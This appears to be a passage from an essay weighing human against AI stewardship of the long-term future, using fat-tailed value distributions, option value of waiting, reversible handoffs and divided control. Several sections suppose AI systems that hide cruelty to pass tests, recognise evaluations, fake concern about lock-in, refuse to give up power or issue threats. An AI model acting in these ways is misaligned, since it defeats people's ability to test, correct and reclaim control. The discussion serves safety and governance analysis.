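So far, A has had only one extreme outcome. Wilkinson's *The unexpected value of the future* considers a distribution with no largest or smallest outcome. One example, the standard Cauchy distribution, gives each value v a probability density of 1/(π(1 + v²)). To find the expected value, you multiply each value by its density and add up the results. Values between 100 and 1,000 contribute about 0.73, and so does each later tenfold range. The positive values therefore add up to infinity and the negative values to minus infinity, so the expected value is undefined.

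Variance is the average squared distance from the expected value, so a future with no expected value has no variance either. Measuring from some other fixed point doesn't help, because the average squared distance is then infinite. If both H and A have tails like this, we can't apply the rule "choose the future with the lower variance".

Wilkinson takes this possibility seriously because of a model of the distant future, starting from a time beyond which we can make no specific predictions. By then, civilisation may have spread into clusters too far apart to affect one another. Each cluster can die out or produce new ones, and producing new ones is at least as likely. Total value depends on how many clusters there are, how long they last, and whether life in them is good or bad on average. In the simplest version, good and bad are equally likely, and the density of extreme values falls in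 proportion to 1/|v|^1.5. This distribution has even fatter tails than the Cauchy. The chance of a value at least 100 times as extreme is only ten times lower, compared with 100 times lower under the Cauchy.

The model would be wrong if unlimited growth is physically impossible or if a single disaster could destroy every cluster. But even a small probability that it is right gives the overall distribution the same kind of tails. Someone who ranks options only by expected value then can't rank any of them, even to say that saving a child is better than doing nothing or that two breakfast cereals are equally good choices.

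Some measures of spread are still defined for a Cauchy distribution, such as the width of its middle half, and a person could choose the future where this width is smaller. But that measure ignores the best and worst quarters of the possibilities, which include most of what worries people about unpredictable futures.

Wilkinson's repair, Invariant Value Theory, leaves out the same small share of probability at each end of the distribution and averages the rest. It then uses the number this average approaches as that share shrinks toward zero. A stronger version compares two options by matching the worst 1% of one with the worst 1% of the other, and so on through the whole distribution. If saving a child adds the same amount to every outcome, this method correctly gives that amount as the difference between the two options.

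On this theory, two symmetrical distributions with the same centre are equally good even if one is much wider, so a wide spread doesn't count against a future. But the repair brings back fanaticism in a stronger form, because a small imbalance between the tails is decisive. If good extremes are slightly more likely than bad ones, even a tiny increase in the chance of reaching that distant future is better than any finite benefit now. If bad extremes are more likely, the same reasoning favours extinction.

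The same distribution also gives an argument for risk aversion. Suppose a person replaces each gain by its fourth root, and each loss by minus the fourth root of its size. Extreme values then shrink enough for the average to exist, even in Wilkinson's model. Taking square roots wouldn't be enough. Wilkinson suggests that people's need to compare their options could be a reason to adopt an attitude to risk that makes comparison possible.

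But the argument supports caution only about gains. With the fourth root, a certain gain of 16 is as good as an even chance of 256 or nothing. A certain loss of 16 is as bad as an even chance of losing 256 or nothing, so a person would rather take an even chance of losing 200 than lose 16 for certain. The argument therefore doesn't support someone who fears the worst outcomes of an AI-led future. It also doesn't end fanaticism, because the fourth root has no upper limit. A one-in-a-million chance of a prize is better than a certain gain once the prize is more than 10²⁴ times as large.

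Wilkinson also doubts the argument because people's attitudes to risk shouldn't depend on whether the universe happens to allow endless growth, and because there are strong independent arguments for risk neutrality.

### Which steward the extremes belong to

Extreme outcomes affect the choice between H and A only if they are more likely under one steward than the other. If both have a one-in-a-million chance of being worth a billion, both gain 1,000 points of expected value and A stays about 7 points ahead. If both have the same chance of minus a billion, a risk-avoidant person still prefers H by about the same margin as before. Under Wilkinson's repair, too, identical tails cancel, so the choice depends on the ordinary outcomes.

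There is some reason to expect similar tails in human-led and AI-led futures. Extreme futures depend mainly on what physics allows and how far civilisation spreads, and people with advanced AI systems could probably do most of what AI stewards could. But AI stewards might expand faster or last longer, which would make both tails fatter in an AI-led future. Davidson's view that AI values are more uncertain than human ones also suggests fatter tails there. However, the risk of a cruel dictator could make the bad tail fatter in a human-led future.

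These considerations are too vague to give probabilities as precise as fanaticism requires. An extra chance of seven in a billion is enough to reverse the ranking, and no realistic test could detect it. A disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance per trial would still not occur in a billion trials about 37% of the time. If A has an extra chance of up to one in a million of an outcome worth either minus a billion or a billion, its expected value could lie anywhere between −963 and 1,037. Under the maximality rule, a fanatic may then choose either future.

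A steward's aims may be a better guide to extreme outcomes than whether it is human. Wilkinson expects future civilisations to be more likely to seek happiness than misery, and to succeed more often than chance would predict. This is a reason to expect more extremely good outcomes than extremely bad ones from any steward that cares about the welfare of others. A steward indifferent to welfare has no such tendency, although it might still cause enormous suffering as a side effect. A fanatic therefore has more reason to ask what a particular steward wants than to prefer people or AI systems in general.

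## Predictability, reversibility and divided control

So far, a steward's predictability has mattered only because of the outcomes that come with it, but some people may also value predictability for its own sake. Suppose two stewards give the future the same chances of being worth 20 or 40, but people can usually foresee the first steward's decisions and are often surprised by the second's. Anyone who prefers the first steward either cares about something the numbers aren't meant to measure or doubts that they include everything they should.

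### What people want from a predictable steward

The most practical reason to value predictability is that it helps people plan. People save money, train for jobs and sign contracts because they expect the rules to last, and two countries cooperate more easily if each knows what the other will do. These benefits are instrumental. They make lives go better, so the value assigned to each future should already include them, and adding a bonus for predictability would count them twice.

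Planning also needs less predictability than it seems to. People need to know the rules that will apply to them, but a steward can keep those rules steady while making discoveries nobody expected. Predictability can also help people plan for a terrible outcome without making that outcome desirable. For example, a town can prepare better for an attack if it knows when the army will come.

Accountability differs from predictability because it depends on whether people can challenge a decision. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) discusses a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which warned that having a person somewhere in an automated process doesn't make human involvement meaningful. The person must know enough, and be independent enough, to form their own view. Crick adds that they also need permission to act on that view and the practical power to do so in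 the time available. Crick's three tests of human involvement are controllability, authority and contestability. An elected government that often surprises its voters could pass these tests, and a tyrant would fail them even if people could foresee every order. Some people value being able to challenge their rulers even when it doesn't improve decisions, which is different from valuing predictability.

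Trust requires some predictability, mainly of motives. Patients trust a good doctor without being able to predict the diagnosis, because they expect the doctor to try to help them. They might predict a swindler's next move much better without trusting the swindler. Living under a steward one has good reason to trust may be valuable in itself, but that value comes from the steward's goodwill, and being able to predict its actions isn't enough to provide it.

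The wish for a recognisable future is the best candidate for a non-instrumental reason to value predictability. Someone may want people in a thousand years to have families, jokes and religions like ours, even if stranger beings would be happier. But this too is a wish about what the future contains, which is separate from how predictable it is. People could be certain that the future will be utterly alien, or could reach a familiar one by a route nobody foresaw.

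Bentham's Bulldog doubts that human leadership would keep the future recognisable for long. Values change greatly over long periods, and preventing that would require a kind of lock-in, as if the ancient Egyptians had forced every later society to share their values. A society could keep part of the future familiar with less lock-in by fixing a few values, such as a ban on torture, and letting the rest change.

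Some people who say they want a recognisable future may really want to take part in changing it. In *How long is the long reflection?*, Torges (2026) imagines an AI system telling someone that, after more reflection, they would value a particular crystalline structure above all else. Hearing this wouldn't make the person value the crystal. They would have to go through the experiences and arguments that lead to that view, and they might refuse. On this view, people could reasonably accept a very strange future if they had reached it step by step themselves, but reject the same future if a steward delivered it.

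### A steward with fixed values

Fixing a steward's values is a good test of these reasons because it would make the steward extremely predictable. MacAskill's essay on lock-in for Forethought explains how a government with unrivalled power could do this. The government would train an AI system to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it, and make sure that every military and police system obeyed it. It would also keep copies of the original system in several places, so that officials could reload the original for comparison if later versions seemed to be drifting. MacAskill likens reloading it to bringing back Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US constitution.

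Suppose the constitution commits civilisation to a future worth 10. People could plan centuries ahead, but they couldn't hold the steward to account, because its task would be to resist any change to its instructions. They could rely on it to follow the constitution, but would have reason to trust it only if the constitution was good. The future would stay recognisable to whoever wrote the constitution, but perhaps only to them. If a less predictable steward would bring about a future worth 30, easier planning wouldn't seem worth giving up 20 points, especially since those points should already take planning into account.

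Lock-in always makes some feature of the future more predictable, not just in the case of this steward. MacAskill uses a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature is locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then, and far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial probability afterwards. A locked-in feature can still change. If the United States or China came to dominate the world after building superintelligent AI, its government might keep changing, but the range of possible long-run futures could still have narrowed permanently.

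In August 2025, MacAskill estimated that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. Variance falls when events settle which possibility will come about, which can be good or bad news, so his estimate is not a forecast of improvement. The expected fall equals the variance of the value people will expect by the end of the century. For a future with A's variance of 2,081, a fall of a third is about 694, whose square root is 26, so the century's events would typically raise or lower the expected value by something like 26 points. These changes average out to zero.

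### The value of waiting

Learning what the future holds is much more useful if people can still change it. Economists worked out the value of keeping that ability by studying irreversible decisions about land, first in Arrow and Fisher's (1974) *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and in a paper Claude Henry published the same year. Flooding a wilderness valley for a reservoir destroys the wilderness permanently, while preserving it leaves the option of building the reservoir later. Comparing only the average benefits of the two options overlooks the chance to learn more before deciding.

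Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. It is also called "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from an older idea that depends on people's dislike of risk. According to the OECD, quasi-option value requires uncertainty, an irreversible step and an opportunity to learn.

The choice between H and A can have all three. Suppose people stay in charge for now and will learn for certain which of A's outcomes a handoff would bring. They hand off if the outcome would be 90 and otherwise keep H, which averages 30. Waiting this way has an expected value of 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 30 = 54, compared with 37 for an immediate and irreversible handoff and 30 for never handing off.

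| Plan | −40 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 90 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand off now | 10% | 50% | – | – | 40% | 37 |
| Never hand off | – | – | 50% | 50% | – | 30 |
| Wait, and hand off only for 90 | – | – | 30% | 30% | 40% | 54 |

This calculation involves no caution. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula for option value, which is the average value of the best choice people could make after learning, minus the value of the choice that is best on average before learning. Here that is 54 − 37 = 17 points. Option value can't be negative, because people who learn something can still do what they would have done anyway.

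In the table, waiting has first-order dominance over both other plans. Anyone who prefers better futures should therefore wait, whether they are risk-neutral, risk-averse or unsure of A's probabilities, as long as waiting has no drawbacks of its own and the answer is reliable. Waiting has a standard deviation of about 30, three times H's, so someone who cared only about having the narrowest range of outcomes would still reject it.

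Waiting also turns A's wide spread of outcomes into an advantage. If A were certain to be worth 37, waiting would add nothing because there would be nothing to learn. If A's best outcome rose to 100 and its worst fell to −80, an immediate handoff would still be worth 37, but waiting would be worth 58. Lowering the worst outcome further wouldn't change the value of waiting, because people who knew it was coming wouldn't choose A. Fisher notes that a call option, the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, has the same structure. The holder profits if the price soars and can ignore the option if it collapses, so a wider spread of possible prices makes the option worth more.

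### What can go wrong while people wait

An irreversible step can be right even when waiting would bring information, if its early benefits are large enough. For example, an immediate handoff that brought 20 extra points would be worth 57, more than the 54 from waiting. A positive option value therefore doesn't prove that waiting is best. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) corrected a critic who had confused the value of learning with the overall advantage of preserving the land.

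Real tests also make mistakes. If a test is right 80% of the time, people hand off to 80% of the excellent systems and 20% of the others, and the expected value of waiting is 45.8. If the test is right less than about 59% of the time, following its results is worse on average than handing off at once.

Cruel systems may be better than mediocre ones at passing the test, because they have more to hide. If they always pass, and the test is otherwise 80% accurate, waiting is still worth 40.2. But a pass raises the chance that the system is cruel from 10% to about 19%, because the test removes most of the mediocre systems and none of the cruel ones. A system that passes has an expected value of about 50, so a risk-neutral person would hand over power to it. Someone who weights probabilities by r(p) = p² would score it at 22.9, against 25 for H, and keep people in charge. The problem is not only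 theoretical, given the incidents in which AI models suspected that someone was testing them.

How long the answer takes also matters. In 2018 MacAskill imagined ten billion people spending 10,000 years on questions of value, a period that became known as the long reflection. Torges has the impression that people in the field now take seriously the idea that it might take weeks or months, because AI systems could do so much of the thinking. Torges thinks this confuses learning facts with changing values. AI can greatly speed up the first, but people can change what they value only through experience and practice, on the timescale of a human life. A test might therefore quickly show what a system would do with the galaxy, long before people could agree on whether that was worth 90.

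Suppose each year of waiting brings a 1% chance of a disaster that leaves the future worth 0, and that an immediate handoff would avoid this danger. Waiting is better on average only if the answer arrives within 37 years. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, the limit is about 377 years. Waiting 10,000 years would be a bad choice at either rate, but waiting a few months would reduce the future's expected value very little.

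People could lose the option during that time without any such disaster. MacAskill describes how a government that was secure for ten years could use those years to secure itself for another twenty, and then use those twenty to secure another forty. If permanent human control still led to a future worth 30 on average, waiting would beat an immediate handoff as long as the chance of control becoming permanent was below about 71%. If the permanent regime was a dictatorship worth −40, that chance would have to be below about 18%. The argument for waiting therefore depends on keeping human power limited, as well as on keeping AI systems from taking power.

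Good advice could also weaken people's ability to choose. *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) gives the abstract of an essay by the law professor Thomas Smith about machines whose advice is reliably better than the decision-maker's own judgement. Following such advice is often rational, but officials who do so throughout their careers, in institutions that demand reasons only from people who depart from it, may lose the skills that human control requires. Smith thinks telling them to be braver won't help, because each decision to defer was sound. A government in this position could still have the legal power to refuse a handoff but be unable to judge whether it should.

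Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, doubts that there is any stable way for people to stay in charge of superintelligent systems. He sees every alternative to letting AI systems take charge as worse or unlikely to last, except not building superintelligence at all (*Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz, 2026). If he is right, waiting to hand over control means delaying superintelligence itself. People would keep the option of handing over control later, but they would learn less in the meantime because they can't test systems that don't exist.

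The people running the tests may not be neutral either. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, and says the public strongly opposes one. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denies that he or the company supports it. Whatever the true share, people who already want a handover may accept weaker evidence than others would, which is a reason to let outsiders run the tests and set the standard for passing before the results come in.

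### Conditions for a handoff

Bentham's Bulldog's conditions for a handoff, from alignment to a record of good decisions on smaller matters, are in effect a list of things to learn while waiting, and some come with suggested checks. Evidence of alignment could come from systems that stay friendly in important situations where they could misbehave, or from research that reveals their motives by examining their inner workings. Researchers could test philosophical skill by asking professional philosophers whether the systems reason better than the best people do. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that current systems fall short on coherence. Alignment is the hardest condition to check, because good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the system recognises the test.

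Two of the conditions affect predictability in opposite ways. Coherent preferences make a steward easier to predict, but a willingness to change its mind in response to good arguments makes it harder. Someone who wanted predictability for its own sake would drop the second condition and get a steward that permanently kept whatever values it started with, which Bentham's Bulldog considers one of the worst mistakes people could make.

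If power passes to AI systems gradually, there may be no obvious moment to check the conditions. Bentham's Bulldog expects that some steps would still need an explicit decision, such as giving AI systems control of the legal system. That seems right for laws but is less clear for an economy, where thousands of companies could each delegate a little more every year. By the time a legislature voted on the final step, refusing might be very expensive.

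### Taking power back

Waiting works only if people can learn about A before choosing it. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish cases where information comes from research from cases where it comes only from going ahead with development. Biologists can study a forest's plants for medicines without cutting it down, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil off California. When information comes only from development, the case for some development is stronger, and the right amount depends on how much is needed to learn anything.

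People may be able to learn some of what they need to know before handing control to an AI system. Researchers can study its reasoning without giving it power, and a city or company can try it out as a manager. But it may be impossible to learn in advance how the system would behave once nobody could stop it, because good conduct under supervision is weak evidence of how it would act without supervision.

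Making the handoff reversible would also keep the choice open. Suppose people hand over power now, find out what A is like, and take power back unless A is worth 90. If the trial does no lasting harm, the expected value is 54, the same as for waiting. Option value is therefore a reason to choose whichever arrangement lets people learn and then change course, which need not be human control.

However, the worst systems are the least likely to give up power. If the cruel system refuses and the mediocre one agrees, the expected value drops to 0.4 × 90 + 0.5 × 30 + 0.1 × (−40) = 47. If both refuse, it returns to 37. A right to take back control is worth having in the first case, but it protects people only from the mediocre system.

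Bentham's Bulldog proposes that an early handoff include a legal process for people to retake control, something like a constitutional convention, and that developers train AI systems to worry about locking in values. According to Bentham's Bulldog, current models already express such worries when asked, more than most people do. But a deceptive system could express the same worries, so the legal process would need backing that the AI steward couldn't remove, such as human control over part of its computing power or weapons. Keeping that backing would make the handoff less complete.

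Some people might prefer a handoff that nobody could reverse. A Forethought podcast with Bentham's Bulldog discusses whether people should be able to take back control or should "tie ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. People might dismiss a good steward for giving unwelcome advice, such as to make sacrifices for wild animals. Each mistake of this kind would replace a future worth 90 with one worth 30. If only the cruel system refuses to leave, a reversible handoff is still better unless people would dismiss an excellent steward more than about 42% of the time.

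A right to end the arrangement is much weaker than a veto over every decision. Bentham's Bulldog compares such a veto to letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. The comparison is persuasive about skill, but chess players agree on what counts as winning, while stewards and people may disagree about what counts as success. People who can't judge each decision can still have good reason to end the arrangement, just as a patient who can't judge each step of an operation can have good reason to want a different surgeon.

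Bentham's Bulldog argues that starting with human control and perhaps passing power to AI later isn't obviously less risky than starting with AI control and perhaps returning power to people, because people have kept harmful institutions going for very long periods. The better order depends on who would give up power when they should. People have a mixed record, since many governments have left office after losing elections and many dictators have refused to leave. AI systems have no record with power on that scale, which for now favours starting with people.

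### Dividing control

People could also divide control with an AI steward. Suppose each controls half of all resources and produces half of what it would have produced alone. If the values add up and the two outcomes are independent, the expected value is (30 + 37) ÷ 2 = 33.5. The variance is (100 + 2,081) ÷ 4 = 545, which gives a standard deviation of about 23, half of A's.

The chance of a future worse than nothing falls from 10% to 5%, and the worst possible value rises from −40 to −10. A risk-neutral person would still give everything to A, but division suits people who are close to undecided between H and A. At k = 1.29, the level of caution that leaves someone indifferent between the two, each scores 28.2 and division scores 28.6. At k = 2, division scores 20.6, better than A but worse than H.

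Results in the two halves might be positively correlated, for instance because both used the same AI models, in which case the standard deviation could rise to about 27. The worst case also improves only in total. If the AI steward were cruel, the beings in its half would suffer just as much, however well people fared elsewhere.

An equal split may not be the best one. Bentham's Bulldog proposes a compromise in which people keep the solar system and much else. Each side could get nearly everything it cared about, because most people's moral concerns are about Earth and its surroundings, and distant resources take a very long time to reach. On the total view, giving up one star system out of 10²² loses almost no value.

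That bargain works only for people whose concerns are local. Someone who thinks slavery is wrong doesn't mind it less when it happens in another galaxy, and a second planet wouldn't make up for it. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that people would object to torture chambers in distant space, and that many would be horrified by a huge population of barely happy lives. An agreement to divide resources would therefore probably need some rules that applied everywhere.

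Dividing control would also require a way to keep the peace. If the cruel version of A conquered the human half whenever it had the chance, the whole future would be worth −40 in those cases. The expected value of dividing control would then drop from 33.5 to 30, no better than leaving everything to people, and the outcome would be much less certain.

MacAskill gives reasons to think a division might last. If defending a star system is much easier than conquering one, even a weak group could hold its territory indefinitely. Two powers could also sign a treaty and build all their military and police systems to obey it, if each could inspect the other's systems well enough to verify this. Both would have reason to agree, since war and economic conflict waste resources. But the same conditions would make the first division very hard to correct. If each star system went to whoever arrived first,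 a temporary lead at the start of space settlement could permanently decide who owned the galaxy.

Secure borders wouldn't prevent threats. A steward that didn't care about suffering could threaten to create enormous numbers of miserable minds in its own territory unless the other steward gave it more resources. The more the other steward cared about suffering anywhere, the more effective the threat would be. A policy of refusing all such demands would give rivals less reason to make them, but a rival that misjudged the steward's resolve might carry out the threat. In the example, a 5% chance that a war or a carried-out threat left the whole future worth −40 would cancel the advantage of dividing control over leaving everything to people. A single steward wouldn't face this danger unless it met another civilisation.

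Whether an AI system would fight for more also depends on its attitude to risk. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a Forethought article, proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources, so that they would take a guaranteed $40 over a 50% chance of $100. In one example, a misaligned system values wealth of w dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01w). It thinks there is a 50% chance that a rebellion would succeed and a 51% chance that people would keep a promise to pay it. An offer worth about $394, or roughly ten cents a day, is enough to make it cooperate. The method fails for a system that is nearly certain it would win, as an established steward might be. Training a steward to be risk-averse about its own wealth also wouldn't make it cautious with other people's lives.
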